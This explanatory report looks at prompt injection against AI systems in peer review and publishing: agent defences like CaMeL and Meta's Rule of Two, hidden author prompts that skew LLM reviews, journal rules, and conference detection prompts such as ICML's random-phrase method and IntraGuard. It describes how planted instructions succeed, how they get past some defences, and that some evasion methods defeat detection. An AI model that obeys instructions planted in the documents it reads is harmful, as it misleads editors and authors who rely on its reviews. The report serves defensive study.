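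CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, another benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, it reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss on the AgentDojo tasks was also substantial, and again smaller for the strongest models. One difficulty is that the model has to write its program before it sees any data. It can't write code to read a tool's results unless it knows their format, so the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output.

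*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences with adaptive attacks. An attacking model had six rounds to improve each planted instruction, using only feedback on whether earlier versions had worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. All five were smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which may be worse at writing the programs CaMeL relies on.

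Progent, a simpler defence, also did well. It applies least privilege to each task by limiting an agent to the tool calls that the user's request seems to need. With GPT-4o mini, it reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 52.4 to 7.7 per cent. Across the models tested, it lowered the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points. It may be the better choice for a publisher without the staff to write and maintain detailed policies.

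The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. Fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o mini succeeded 43.3 per cent of the time when the request specified everything, and 63.9 per cent when the agent had to get details, such as a payment amount, from a document. The rate rose to 87.5 per cent when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said.

Requests of this last kind can also defeat CaMeL's fixed plan. In one test from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the user asked an agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The model wrote a program with an option for every available tool, so the instructions in the file could determine which tools were used. Two attacks succeeded this way when the security policies were off. Turning the policies on blocked every attack in the study, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. An editor should therefore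 ask the assistant to list the changes a referee wants, rather than to do whatever the referee says.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some of the planted instructions in the AgentDojo benchmark replace information the agent needs, such as the contents of a bill it has to pay. No agent could complete these tasks, whatever defence it used, so low completion rates under attack are not always caused by the defence.

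### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick check that does not require special software. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

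An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as approval by a person.

The journal's original assistant has all three properties, because it reads authors' text, can access confidential manuscripts and can write to the website. The journal can remove the third when the assistant reviews a submission by letting it return text only to the editor. Removing the first would defeat the assistant's purpose, since nearly everything a journal assesses comes from outsiders.

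Meta also lets an agent change its configuration during a session if the change blocks the route an attack would need. For example, the assistant could search the web for related papers, then permanently lose network access before it opened the confidential manuscript. A web page could still bias the review, but it could not make the assistant send the manuscript anywhere. Starting a new session also helps, but only if the assistant does not carry over notes influenced by outsiders' text.

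The rule is harder to apply to accounts that post automatically. Remoteli.io's Twitter bot apparently had no private data to leak, so it would satisfy the rule unless the company's account counted as a sensitive system. A publisher should treat its account as a sensitive system, because readers will attribute whatever appears there to the publisher.

### The editorial assistant with these limits

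Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining several patterns because no single pattern suits every task. The table shows how the journal could combine them for its assistant.

| Task | What the software blocks | What an editor has to approve | What the journal loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a submission | Opening other submissions, using the network | Nothing, since only the editor receives the summary | The assistant can't follow links to data |
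| Score a paper and recommend a decision | Sending decision letters, writing free text in the score field | The decision | Automatic rejections |
| Email an author | Addresses from outside the journal's records | The message | Quick replies to people the journal has no record of |
| Draft a post about an accepted paper | Publishing, changing existing posts | The release | Posts at night or at weekends |
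| Answer readers' questions | Using comments as source material, reading unpublished papers | Any answer that will appear publicly | Answers about the discussion below an article |

With these limits, a manipulated model cannot publish a post, reject a paper or send a manuscript to a stranger on its own. The approvals help only if editors examine what they approve. Willison expected users to start clicking "OK" as fast as possible, so the journal should require approval only for steps that affect people outside it.

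### Wrong text from a secure process

These designs control actions and the movement of data, but they don't ensure that a summary or review is accurate. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include three of CaMeL's developers, acknowledge this limit for the code-then-execute pattern that CaMeL is based on. In their example, an assistant writes a program to email the user's schedule to his boss. An instruction planted in the calendar can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can change the email's text.

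Authors have hidden requests for favourable reviews in manuscripts. Complying with such a request requires no extra tool, new recipient or confidential data, so the software can follow the approved plan at every step while the quarantined model still writes a biased review. That model is an ordinary LLM reading the same manuscript, so isolating it does not make it harder to influence.

Tracking where text came from doesn't solve the problem either, because every sentence of an honest summary also comes from the manuscript. A policy that kept untrusted material off the news page would block all the journal's posts about papers, while allowing it would let biased posts through too.

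*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that only two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, including the planted text, which AgentDojo counted as a successful attack. Other systems that track information flow had trouble with the same cases, which the paper interprets as a limit of the whole approach, not a fault in one design. A newsroom tool that quotes readers' comments would face the same problem.

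False data is also harder to stop than planted instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, planted instructions succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, with or without a defence. False data attacks succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 23.1 per cent with its normal policies. CaMeL's strict mode stopped them all, but the paper warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems. Strict mode also cannot check whether a paper deserves its score.

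Meta likewise cautions that following the Rule of Two is not enough to prevent misinformation in an agent's response. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a partial remedy, which is to have the model cite the passage behind each point. In their example of a tool that summarises product reviews, the citations help a user confirm a product's advantages but may not reveal why the model passed over a rival. An editor could use such citations to check a result the assistant praised, but not to find a weakness it left out.

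## Editors, reviewers and journal rules

Access limits can stop a manipulated assistant from publishing or rejecting anything by itself, but the editor who approves its work still has to judge whether the text is sound. The editor has to notice any instruction planted in the manuscript, notice when the assistant's summary or review is skewed, and reach a decision that doesn't depend on the assistant. These are separate tasks, and an editor who reads only the assistant's output can't do any of them reliably.

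### Why reading the output is not enough

A model may follow an instruction planted in a manuscript without any mention of it in the review. Keuper found in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* that hidden instructions clearly shifted most models' ratings but seemed to have little effect on their summaries. An editor who compared such a summary with the abstract would find nothing wrong, and might therefore trust the rating more.

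A skewed review is hard to recognise without a neutral one for comparison. The models Keuper tested leaned towards acceptance even without hidden instructions. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI reviewers, tested on real ICLR 2025 submissions, favoured prestigious institutions, marked down cautious writing and were swayed by confident rebuttals that offered no evidence. A favourable review may therefore be due to hidden instructions, the prestige of the institution or the quality of the paper.

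An editor should note her own view of a paper before opening the assistant's recommendation, because it is hard to judge the paper independently after seeing it.

To check a model's output, an editor needs to compare it with the source. To catch omissions in a summary, the editor has to read the manuscript first and then look for its main points in the summary. The editor should also have the log of the text the model received, since hidden words may appear only there.

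Editors should assess a random sample of submissions without AI and compare their assessments with the assistant's. If planted text distorts the assistant's assessment of 1 per cent of papers, a sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such paper, and a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. But editors and assistants will also disagree about many honest papers, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of manipulation. The sample gives better evidence of whether the assistant is generally too lenient. For the largest disagreements, staff can check the record of what the model was given.

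### Evidence on human checking

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed 1,486 people who had reviewed for ICML 2026 or overseen its reviews. Of the reviewers who had used an LLM, 83.7 per cent said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, and 82.6 per cent stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews.

These answers probably make reviewers as a whole look better than they are. Winners of the conference's top reviewing award made up 41 per cent of the reviewers in the survey but 25 per cent of all reviewers, and the organisers excluded people they had caught breaking the LLM rules. One respondent admitted that an LLM may sometimes have influenced them to change their final judgement.

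Tests of performance are less encouraging. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. The experiment tested how well people read papers rather than how well they check AI output, but a reviewer who misses a flaw in a paper will also fail to notice that an AI review left it out.

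People who judge reviews can also mistake length for quality. In an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. LLMs can easily produce long reviews, so a manipulated review may seem thorough to an editor.

Reviewers do not always accept an AI system's suggestions. In a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, 27 per cent of reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who did not know which were which found them more informative. The figure does not show whether the other reviewers were right to ignore the feedback. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied too much on automated advice in some cases and rejected accurate advice in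 others.

None of these studies gave editors manipulated AI reviews and counted how many the editors caught. A publisher could run such a test by adding summaries with known omissions to its editors' normal queue and counting how many are sent back. It would have to withdraw the test items before they affected a real decision.

### AI-assisted reviews and acceptance

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how AI-assisted reviews affect decisions. The researchers ran all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024, which are public, through GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text. After correcting for the detector's false positives on reviews from before ChatGPT, they estimated that at least 15.8 per cent of the 2024 reviews had involved an LLM.

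AI-assisted reviews gave scores an average of 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper, on a scale of 1 to 10. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4 per cent of the time.

To measure the effect on acceptance, the researchers matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had only human reviews. Both papers in a pair had the same number of reviews and identical scores on all but one. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, or 4.9 points among borderline papers. The senior reviewers who weighed the scores evidently did not correct for the difference, though they had no reliable way to tell which reviews an LLM had helped write.

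The study did not involve hidden prompts, and it could not distinguish reviewers who had an LLM polish their English from those who had it judge the paper. Reviewers who use LLMs may also be more lenient to begin with.

Later work supports this finding. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews and found that reviews linked to LLMs were more lenient towards weaker papers. In their experiments with fully generated reviews, the ratings were also closer together. If a journal ranks papers by such ratings, even a small increase caused by planted text could move a paper past many others.

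*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had received both. When one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, the average human score ranked the accepted paper higher about 82 per cent of the time (counting ties as half), and the average AI score about 71 per cent. The gap doesn't prove that the human reviews were more accurate, because the people who made the decisions had read the human reviews and may have given them more weight.

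The only randomised comparison among these studies comes from ICML 2026. Some reviewers worked under a conservative policy that banned LLMs, and others under a permissive policy that let them use LLMs to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge papers. Kim and colleagues report that 27.0 per cent of papers randomly moved to the conservative policy were accepted, compared with 26.5 per cent of those left under the permissive policy. On 940 papers with reviews from both randomised groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 on a six-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

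This result does not contradict the ICLR 2024 study, because the trial compared rules rather than actual use. A detector classified 48.2 per cent of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4 per cent under the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues note that the rules did change behaviour, so disobedience alone can't explain the lack of an effect. But the share of reviews classified as human-written differed by only 13 percentage points. If AI assistance raised scores as much as it did at ICLR 2024, adjusted for the shorter scale, a difference of that size would move the average by about 0.01 points, far too little for the trial to detect.

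### AAAI-26's official AI reviews

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence commissioned its own AI reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-5-based system that reviewed all 22,977 papers that entered full review for the 2026 conference. The reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

In the first phase, each paper received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer. Senior committee members read all the reviews and decided which papers went on to the second phase, in which authors could reply and more people reviewed the papers. Humans made every decision, but they read the AI review first.

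Leaving out scores was a useful protection because a hidden request for a higher score had no score to raise. Such a request could still have softened the written criticism. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) also promises safeguards that detect and flag hidden prompts and other attacks, and says the organisers tested the system against known attacks. It gives no detection or false positive rates. The organisers have kept the system's exact prompts secret to make attacks harder, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to test the system.

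The system gave the model both the PDF and an OCR version of it, mainly so that the model could read equations and tables correctly. OpenAI's software passes on a PDF's extracted text as well as its page images, so hidden text in the PDF could have reached the model.

After the system wrote the reviews, a second model checked them for problems such as offensive language, revealed identities and missing sections, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. The second model was not given the papers, so it could not have detected that a polite, complete review had left out a serious flaw. An earlier step compared each draft review with the paper, but it used the same model and file as the drafting step, so text planted in the paper could have influenced it too.

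In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and focused more on minor points. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 49.4 per cent agreed that the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and 13.8 per cent said it had changed their view of the paper. The 13.8 per cent figure may be too low, because people do not always notice what has influenced them.

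Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on papers into which a model had inserted 783 errors, and compared it with a single review prompt.

| Type of inserted error | Found with a single prompt (%) | Found by the full system (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Story, such as the problem and claimed contribution | 35 | 67 |
| Presentation | 42 | 57 |
| Evaluations | 52 | 75 |
| Correctness | 61 | 76 |
| Significance | 26 | 45 |
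| All | 43 | 64 |

The full system did much better than the single prompt but still missed more than a third of the errors, even without a planted instruction. An editor therefore can't conclude from a lack of criticism that a paper is sound or that tampering occurred.

The step that examined significance found 82 of 154 errors, but the final reviews mentioned only 69, so at least 13 errors were found and then dropped. A reader of the final reviews could not know this, but an auditor could find such cases because the organisers saved the output of every step.

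### Rules for authors

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection, which it defines as inserting specially crafted text to manipulate LLMs. The conference may reject the paper and every other submission by the same authors, even if some of them did not know about the prompt. It also keeps a list of people who have broken its ethics rules and may share it with other conferences and journals. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn the heads of research groups that one offending paper could get all their submissions rejected.

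ICML's rule should deter authors from copying a prompt off social media, and it gives senior researchers a strong reason to check files before submission. It can also punish people who did nothing wrong, though its requirement of intention protects an education researcher whose appendix happens to contain marking instructions. The rule also leaves gaps that no rule can easily close. An author who has software rephrase an abstract to please an AI reviewer, as in Gal's experiment, may have the same intention as one who copies a prompt, but the result looks like ordinary editing and ICML would struggle to prove that it wasn't.

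ICML treats a failed attempt as a violation. Anagha Nair, writing for the author-services company Enago, quotes an ICML statement that compares hidden prompts to bribery, where an author who offers a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer should not accept it. This position is also practical, because a journal seldom knows whether a referee gave the manuscript to an LLM, so a rule that required proof of an effect would almost never apply. Taylor & Francis likewise retracted a paper over a hidden prompt although nobody had shown that the prompt influenced a review.

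Opinions differ more on how serious the offence is. Rouzrokh's *AI Manipulation of the Peer Review Process* describes some academics who see clear misconduct, because hiding text takes deliberate technical work, and others who see a misguided protest against reviewers who hand their job to AI. Lin later softened his verdict. A journal can treat every attempt as a violation and still vary the penalty, for example depending on who added the text, what it requested and whether the other authors knew.

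The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, offers less specific help. Its 2014 statement on inappropriate manipulation of peer review predates LLM reviewers, so a journal that relies on it has to argue that it covers hidden prompts. On 1 July 2025, COPE held a forum on AI dilemmas in publishing. Zhou and Soulière (2025) write in *From Detection to Disclosure* that participants raised far more points than the session could discuss. A journal that wants its rules on hidden prompts to be clear to authors should therefore mention them explicitly in its own instructions.

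### Rules for reviewers and editors

ICLR 2026 let authors and reviewers use LLMs if they disclosed this and took responsibility for the results. Under its published policy, reviewers who post false claims or invented references may have their own papers rejected. The organisers use AI detectors only to choose which cases to examine, and act only if a senior committee member finds concrete evidence.

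This gives reviewers a reason to check what an LLM has written, and protects them from being punished for a detector's mistake. But it works best against reviews that are visibly bad. A review that follows a hidden request may contain only mild criticism and a high score, with no false statements. ICLR also asks authors to report poor reviews, but authors have little reason to report a review that is too kind.

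Other publishers, such as Elsevier, do not allow AI in peer review. A major reason for banning uploads is confidentiality, and Rouzrokh calls reviewing a submission with a commercial chatbot a serious breach. A ban also keeps hidden prompts away from reviewers' chatbots if reviewers obey it, but it does not protect the publisher's own screening tools, which read the same files.

Many reviewers break the rules on LLM use. In the ICML survey, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive policy reported at least one use that the policy explicitly prohibited. Common reasons were workload, time pressure and uncertainty about the limits. A ban also gives reviewers a reason to hide their LLM use, so an editor may not know which reviews need closer checking.

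ICML's permissive policy required reviewers to use tools that limit how long they keep data and do not train on it. These rules protect authors' confidentiality but do not make a model less vulnerable to instructions planted in a paper. About two thirds of the reviewers who used LLMs did so to help them understand the paper, which the permissive policy allowed. A summary skewed by a planted instruction could therefore influence a reviewer who followed every rule and wrote the whole review themselves.

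Editors also need rules on using LLMs. ICML gave no specific guidance on LLMs to its area chairs, who oversee each paper's reviews and recommend a decision. Of the 160 area chairs who answered a survey, 75 had used an LLM. Among the 72 who described how, nearly half had used it to combine the reviewers' opinions. An error at this stage is harder to catch than one in a single review, because fewer people check the result.

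### Editorial responsibility under the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. It exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control, as long as a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* confirms that the obligation has applied since 2 August 2026. The later date of 2 December 2026 concerns a different provision, Article 50(2), according to Hogan Lovells' *The European Commission issues draft guidelines on the transparency requirements*. In a communication dated 20 July, the European Commission (2026) set out guidelines for applying Article 50, with formal adoption to follow once all translations were ready.

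In these guidelines, the European Commission defines human review as someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examining the substance and, at a minimum, checking the facts. Spell-checking, automated review, a written policy alone and quick approval without real engagement do not qualify. Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find out easily who holds it and how to contact them.

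The table applies the guidelines to the journal with the editorial assistant, assuming that its news posts concern matters of public interest.

| Text | Label required under Article 50(4)? |
|---|---|
| Summary of a submission for the editor | No, because the journal does not publish it |
| AI-written news post that goes out unread | Yes |
| The same post after an editor has checked its substance and facts | No, if someone holds editorial responsibility |
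| The same post after AI has changed its substance following approval | Yes |
| Chatbot answer that only the reader who asked can see | No |

Peer review of the paper would not exempt a post about it, because the referees never saw the post.

The exemption gives publishers a legal reason to do more than click to approve a post, but it does not require them to look for manipulation. An editor could confirm every fact in a post and still miss an omission. A label would not help readers much in that case, because it would disclose that AI wrote the text but not what is missing.

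## Hidden prompts that organisers plant to catch AI-written reviews

Rules against LLM reviewing are hard to enforce, because an editor seldom knows how a referee wrote a review. In 2026 two large machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, tried to find out with detection prompts, hidden instructions that the organisers add to manuscripts before sending them to referees. If a referee uploads the file to a chatbot, the chatbot may follow the instruction and put particular words into the review. The organisers search the reviews for those words. Detection prompts exploit the same weakness as an author's hidden request for praise, but the words they add don't favour anyone, so they meet Lin's condition for a genuine trap.

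### Drawing the words at random

Rao, Kumar and colleagues designed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) to protect referees who write their own reviews. Ordinary detectors of AI-written text look for stylistic features rare in human writing. A referee who writes in that style will trigger such a detector repeatedly, even if its average false positive rate is low. Human style also changes, partly because people now read so much LLM text.

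Rao and colleagues therefore check reviews for a specific phrase rather than judging their style. The organisers make a long list of phrases and draw one at random for each paper. A referee who doesn't use an LLM doesn't know which phrase was drawn, so it can appear in their review only by chance.

The researchers tried three lists: 1,200 possible openings, such as "The study examines the key issue"; 1,000 rare technical terms; and 109,989 invented citations, made by combining 9,999 common surnames with the years 2014 to 2024. When they hid the instruction in white text, an average of 98.6 per cent of AI reviews included the invented citation. At least 94 per cent of the citations survived when another model paraphrased the review. The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the statistical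 method does not depend on the model.

### The chance of accusing an innocent referee

Suppose a referee writes a review without an LLM, and it happens to contain *v* of the *N* phrases on a list. The organisers drew the phrase for this paper from that list independently of the review, so the chance that the review contains it is *v*/*N*. With two citations from the list of 109,989, the chance is about 1 in 55,000.

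A conference checks thousands of reviews, which gives it thousands of chances to make a mistake. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false accusation in the whole set. It can't exceed the sum of the individual chances:

family-wise error rate ≤ (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ)/*N*,

where *v*ᵢ is the number of listed phrases in review *i*, and *n* is the number of reviews. For example, the 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 contained an average of 0.025 of the invented citations, or about 700 in total. If all the referees had written their reviews unaided, the chance of even one false accusation would have been at most 700/109,989, or about 0.6 per cent.

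The organisers can calculate this limit because they have both the reviews and the list. If it is too high, they exclude phrases that appear in many reviews, or reviews that contain many phrases, until it is low enough. They have to do this before looking up which phrase belongs to which paper, because knowing that could influence what they exclude.

With the standard Bonferroni correction, the organisers could never flag anyone. The correction divides the permitted risk equally among the reviews, so a total risk of 1 per cent would allow each of the 28,028 reviews a risk of only 1 in 2.8 million. A list of 109,989 phrases is too short for any match to be that certain.

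Rao and colleagues tested their method by adding 100 AI-written reviews to the ICLR 2024 set and limiting the family-wise error rate to 1 per cent. The method flagged none of the original reviews, whichever list it used, but only the longest list was useful.

| List | Phrases | ICLR reviews containing at least one | AI reviews caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 109,989 | 1.9% | 100 |
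| Opening words | 1,200 | 1.2% | 4 |
| Rare technical terms | 1,000 | 99.9% | 0 |

To stay below the limit with the shorter lists, the researchers had to exclude so many reviews and phrases that they lost nearly all the AI-written reviews too.

### How ICML 2026 applied the method

ICML had both a ban on LLMs and a permissive policy because its community disagreed about their use. Every reviewer under the ban had either chosen it or said that both policies were acceptable. The organisers took action only against these reviewers.

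*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers drew two phrases for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. A hidden instruction in the PDF told any LLM that read it to include both phrases in the review. The dictionary allows about 14.4 billion different pairs, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion.

In an update on 26 March, the organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review written under the ban at 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. They don't show the calculation, but the formula above can produce such a figure. A review that happens to contain *v* dictionary phrases contains *v*(*v* − 1)/2 pairs, and the limit on the family-wise error rate is the total number of pairs in all the reviews divided by 14.4 billion. Suppose referees wrote 40,000 reviews under the ban, each containing nine dictionary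 phrases by chance. Each review would then contain 36 pairs, making 1.44 million in total, and dividing that by 14.4 billion gives 0.0001. The real numbers of reviews and phrases may have been quite different.

This calculation accounts only for matches that occur by chance. A review would also match if the referee noticed the hidden text and quoted it in a complaint, so someone read every flagged review to make sure it wasn't just reporting the hidden text. ICML did not use general detectors of AI-written text.

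### The penalties

The search found 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of all reviews at the conference, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM. ICML deleted these reviews. Fifty-one of the reviewers had the phrases in more than half of their reviews, so ICML removed them from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews.

Many of the 506 were also "reciprocal reviewers", authors who review other people's papers as a condition of submitting their own. ICML rejected the 497 submissions that depended on 398 of these reviewers, about 2 per cent of the total. The other 108 of the 506 did not have this role for any paper still under consideration.

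The penalty also affected co-authors who had nothing to do with the offending review, so a very low error rate is essential. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews. Other authors' papers lost a review, and the area chairs might have to find a replacement at short notice.

A match shows that a reviewer used an LLM at some point, but not that they left the whole assessment to a chatbot, although reviewers who upload the PDF to one and paste in its answer are the most likely to be caught. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they are not judging the quality of the review or the reviewer's intentions.

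### Why 795 is a lower bound

The method misses reviewers who find and remove the hidden text, who rewrite the chatbot's answer, or whose chatbot ignores the instruction. It also misses anyone who uses an LLM to understand a paper but writes the review alone. The practice was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so careful rule-breakers had time to adjust. Agarwal and colleagues expected to catch only some of the most careless cases.

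Other evidence suggests that the hidden prompts missed a good deal of LLM use. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, more than a fifth of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, although some uses were probably too minor to leave a trace in the text. *IntraGuard* cites an estimate by Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, that 21 per cent of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were entirely LLM-written. ICLR had different rules, and the estimate depends on the detector's accuracy.

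### What ICML's test shows about current models

Shortly before the submission deadline, ICML's organisers tested the hidden instructions on leading LLMs, and most models followed them more than 80 per cent of the time. This is useful evidence about prompt injection because the organisers needed the text to work on whatever chatbot a reviewer chose. The hidden text was apparently a plain request, not one that software had optimised against a particular model. ICML has not published the exact wording, and Agarwal and colleagues do not name the models or give the number of trials.

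The test shows that hidden text still reached most leading models in early 2026, and that they usually followed it. An author's request for praise may succeed less often, because the two extra phrases requested in the test are harmless and fit easily into an honest review. GPT-5.4, for example, largely resisted a request for praise in the tests by Li and colleagues. A publisher should therefore not treat a model's resistance to requests for praise as proof that it ignores instructions in documents.

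Agarwal and colleagues suggest that success may also have depended on how some models read the PDF. Rao and colleagues had seen this in their earlier tests. When they hid the instruction in white text, the invented citation appeared in every review by both o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they hid it with a font, the citation still appeared in every review by o1-mini but in only 3 per cent of those by Gemini.

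### NeurIPS 2026 and the dispute over trust

In its 2026 conference handbook, NeurIPS (2026) forbids reviewers to share submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs" and authors to attempt prompt injection. The organisers then planted their own prompts in the papers they sent out for review. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the prompts were instructions for an LLM to use telltale phrases, such as "The claims of the paper".

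Many people could write that phrase without help, so finding it in a review proves little unless the organisers drew it at random from a long list. They may well have done so, since Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and led its use at ICML, shared it with the NeurIPS team. But Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, reported finding the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the phrases were also the same, and not just the wording around them, Rao and colleagues' guarantee would not apply, and a reviewer who habitually used those phrases would match on every paper.

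The prompts also caused trouble for authors. Sören Auer, the referee who at first blamed a paper's authors for the hidden text, thinks other reviewers may have made the same mistake and rejected papers because of it. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it replies to every reviewer who reports a prompt and asks them not to penalise the paper. This does not help authors whose reviewers notice the prompt and lower the score without reporting it.

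Auer objects mainly that organisers who set such a trap presume bad faith and damage the relationship on which peer review depends. He says a healthy reviewing culture does not come from "treating your reviewers as suspects", and that conferences should discuss how to use AI instead of prohibiting it. Atito calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism". She accepts that they may filter out some problem cases, but argues that they do not fix the larger faults of peer review, and that reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the most visible part of the system.

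Shah replies that the approach is "viable and feasible", and points to the hundreds of reviewers it caught at ICML. He also reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of people pasting in AI reviews without any effort, though this is his own impression and he has a stake in the method's success. Agarwal and colleagues add that some reviewers they caught wrote to accept responsibility.

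Auer is concerned with organisers' trust in reviewers, while the ICML organisers argue that reviewers who break an explicit promise damage the trust that the whole process relies on. Auer's objection is weaker at ICML, because nobody who strongly preferred to use an LLM had to work under the ban. It also doesn't address authors' expectation that a person will judge their work.

The harm to wrongly suspected authors is easier to prevent, because organisers can tell all reviewers in advance that the files contain hidden text. NeurIPS says it can't discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective. But ICML caught 506 reviewers even though its use of hidden prompts was widely known, so a conference can probably disclose the practice and keep only the phrases secret. *IntraGuard* also recommends that venues disclose such prompts in their guidelines.

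### IntraGuard

*IntraGuard* presents a system meant to make detection prompts harder to remove and effective on more chatbots. It targets reviewers who upload a paper and submit the chatbot's answer unchanged. The hidden text can make the chatbot refuse, warn the user, or include chosen phrases that the organisers can look for later.

The researchers tested IntraGuard between January and March 2026 on the websites of five chatbots, two of which they tried with two models each. They used 120 published papers from 12 conferences and journals, in fields from computer security to psychology, and varied the wording of the reviewer's request. The study covered 17,844 cases, including those for four existing methods tested for comparison. The table gives the success rates for the best of IntraGuard's three ways of hiding text.

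| Chatbot and model | Refusal or warning (%) | Chosen phrases included (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat, Qwen3-Max | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen Chat, Qwen3.5-Plus | 91 | 100 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.1 | 60 | 100 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.2 | 40 | 42 |
| SuperGrok, Grok-4.1 | 62 | 78 |
| Kimi, Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 92 |
| Doubao, Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 85 | 82 |
| Average | 76 | 84 |

The best existing method averaged 34 per cent for refusals and 43 per cent for phrases. IntraGuard's two weaker ways of hiding text averaged 31 to 54 per cent. The altered pages looked the same as the originals in six PDF readers and browsers, and preparing a paper took about a second on an ordinary computer. IntraGuard's best version sometimes interfered slightly with copying text from the page.

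Unlike a hidden phrase, a refusal can stop a reviewer before they submit anything, so nobody has to be accused and no other author loses a review. But a refusal also reveals the trap, and on most of the chatbots it worked less often than a hidden phrase.

IntraGuard's evidence on false accusations is weaker than that of Rao and colleagues. Its main test used the phrases "In summary" and "Specifically", which both appeared in 0.05 per cent of 90,034 reviews from ICLR 2026, which had no hidden prompts. A search would therefore have wrongly flagged about 45 reviews. Longer phrases reduced the rate to 0.00 per cent, but a rate measured on past reviews does not protect a reviewer who often uses those phrases. The paper mentions ICML's random draw as a practical option, and a conference that adopted IntraGuard would need something similar.

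The researchers also tested 11 ways of evading the system, using 12 papers and one chatbot. Each way of hiding text failed completely against two of these evasion methods. The researchers argue that reviewers who use a chatbot to save effort will rarely bother to evade the system, and that the risk of exposure will deter others. The 506 reviewers caught at ICML, most of them presumably familiar with machine learning, give this argument some support. The argument would be less convincing if simple evasion tools became widely available.

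### Conflict with other safeguards

Detection prompts work only if a chatbot reads the hidden text and follows it. Removing invisible text, converting pages to images and training models to ignore instructions in documents all prevent this, no matter who planted the text.

A journal can avoid the conflict within its own systems by keeping separate copies. It should first scan the author's file, record any hidden text and make a clean copy for its own assistant. It should then add a detection prompt to the copy for referees. If it scanned the files after adding the prompts, it would find its own in every file and might miss one an author had added. It also has to keep the referees' copy out of its other tools. For example, an AI system approved for reviewing could insert the chosen phrases and make a permitted review look like a violation.

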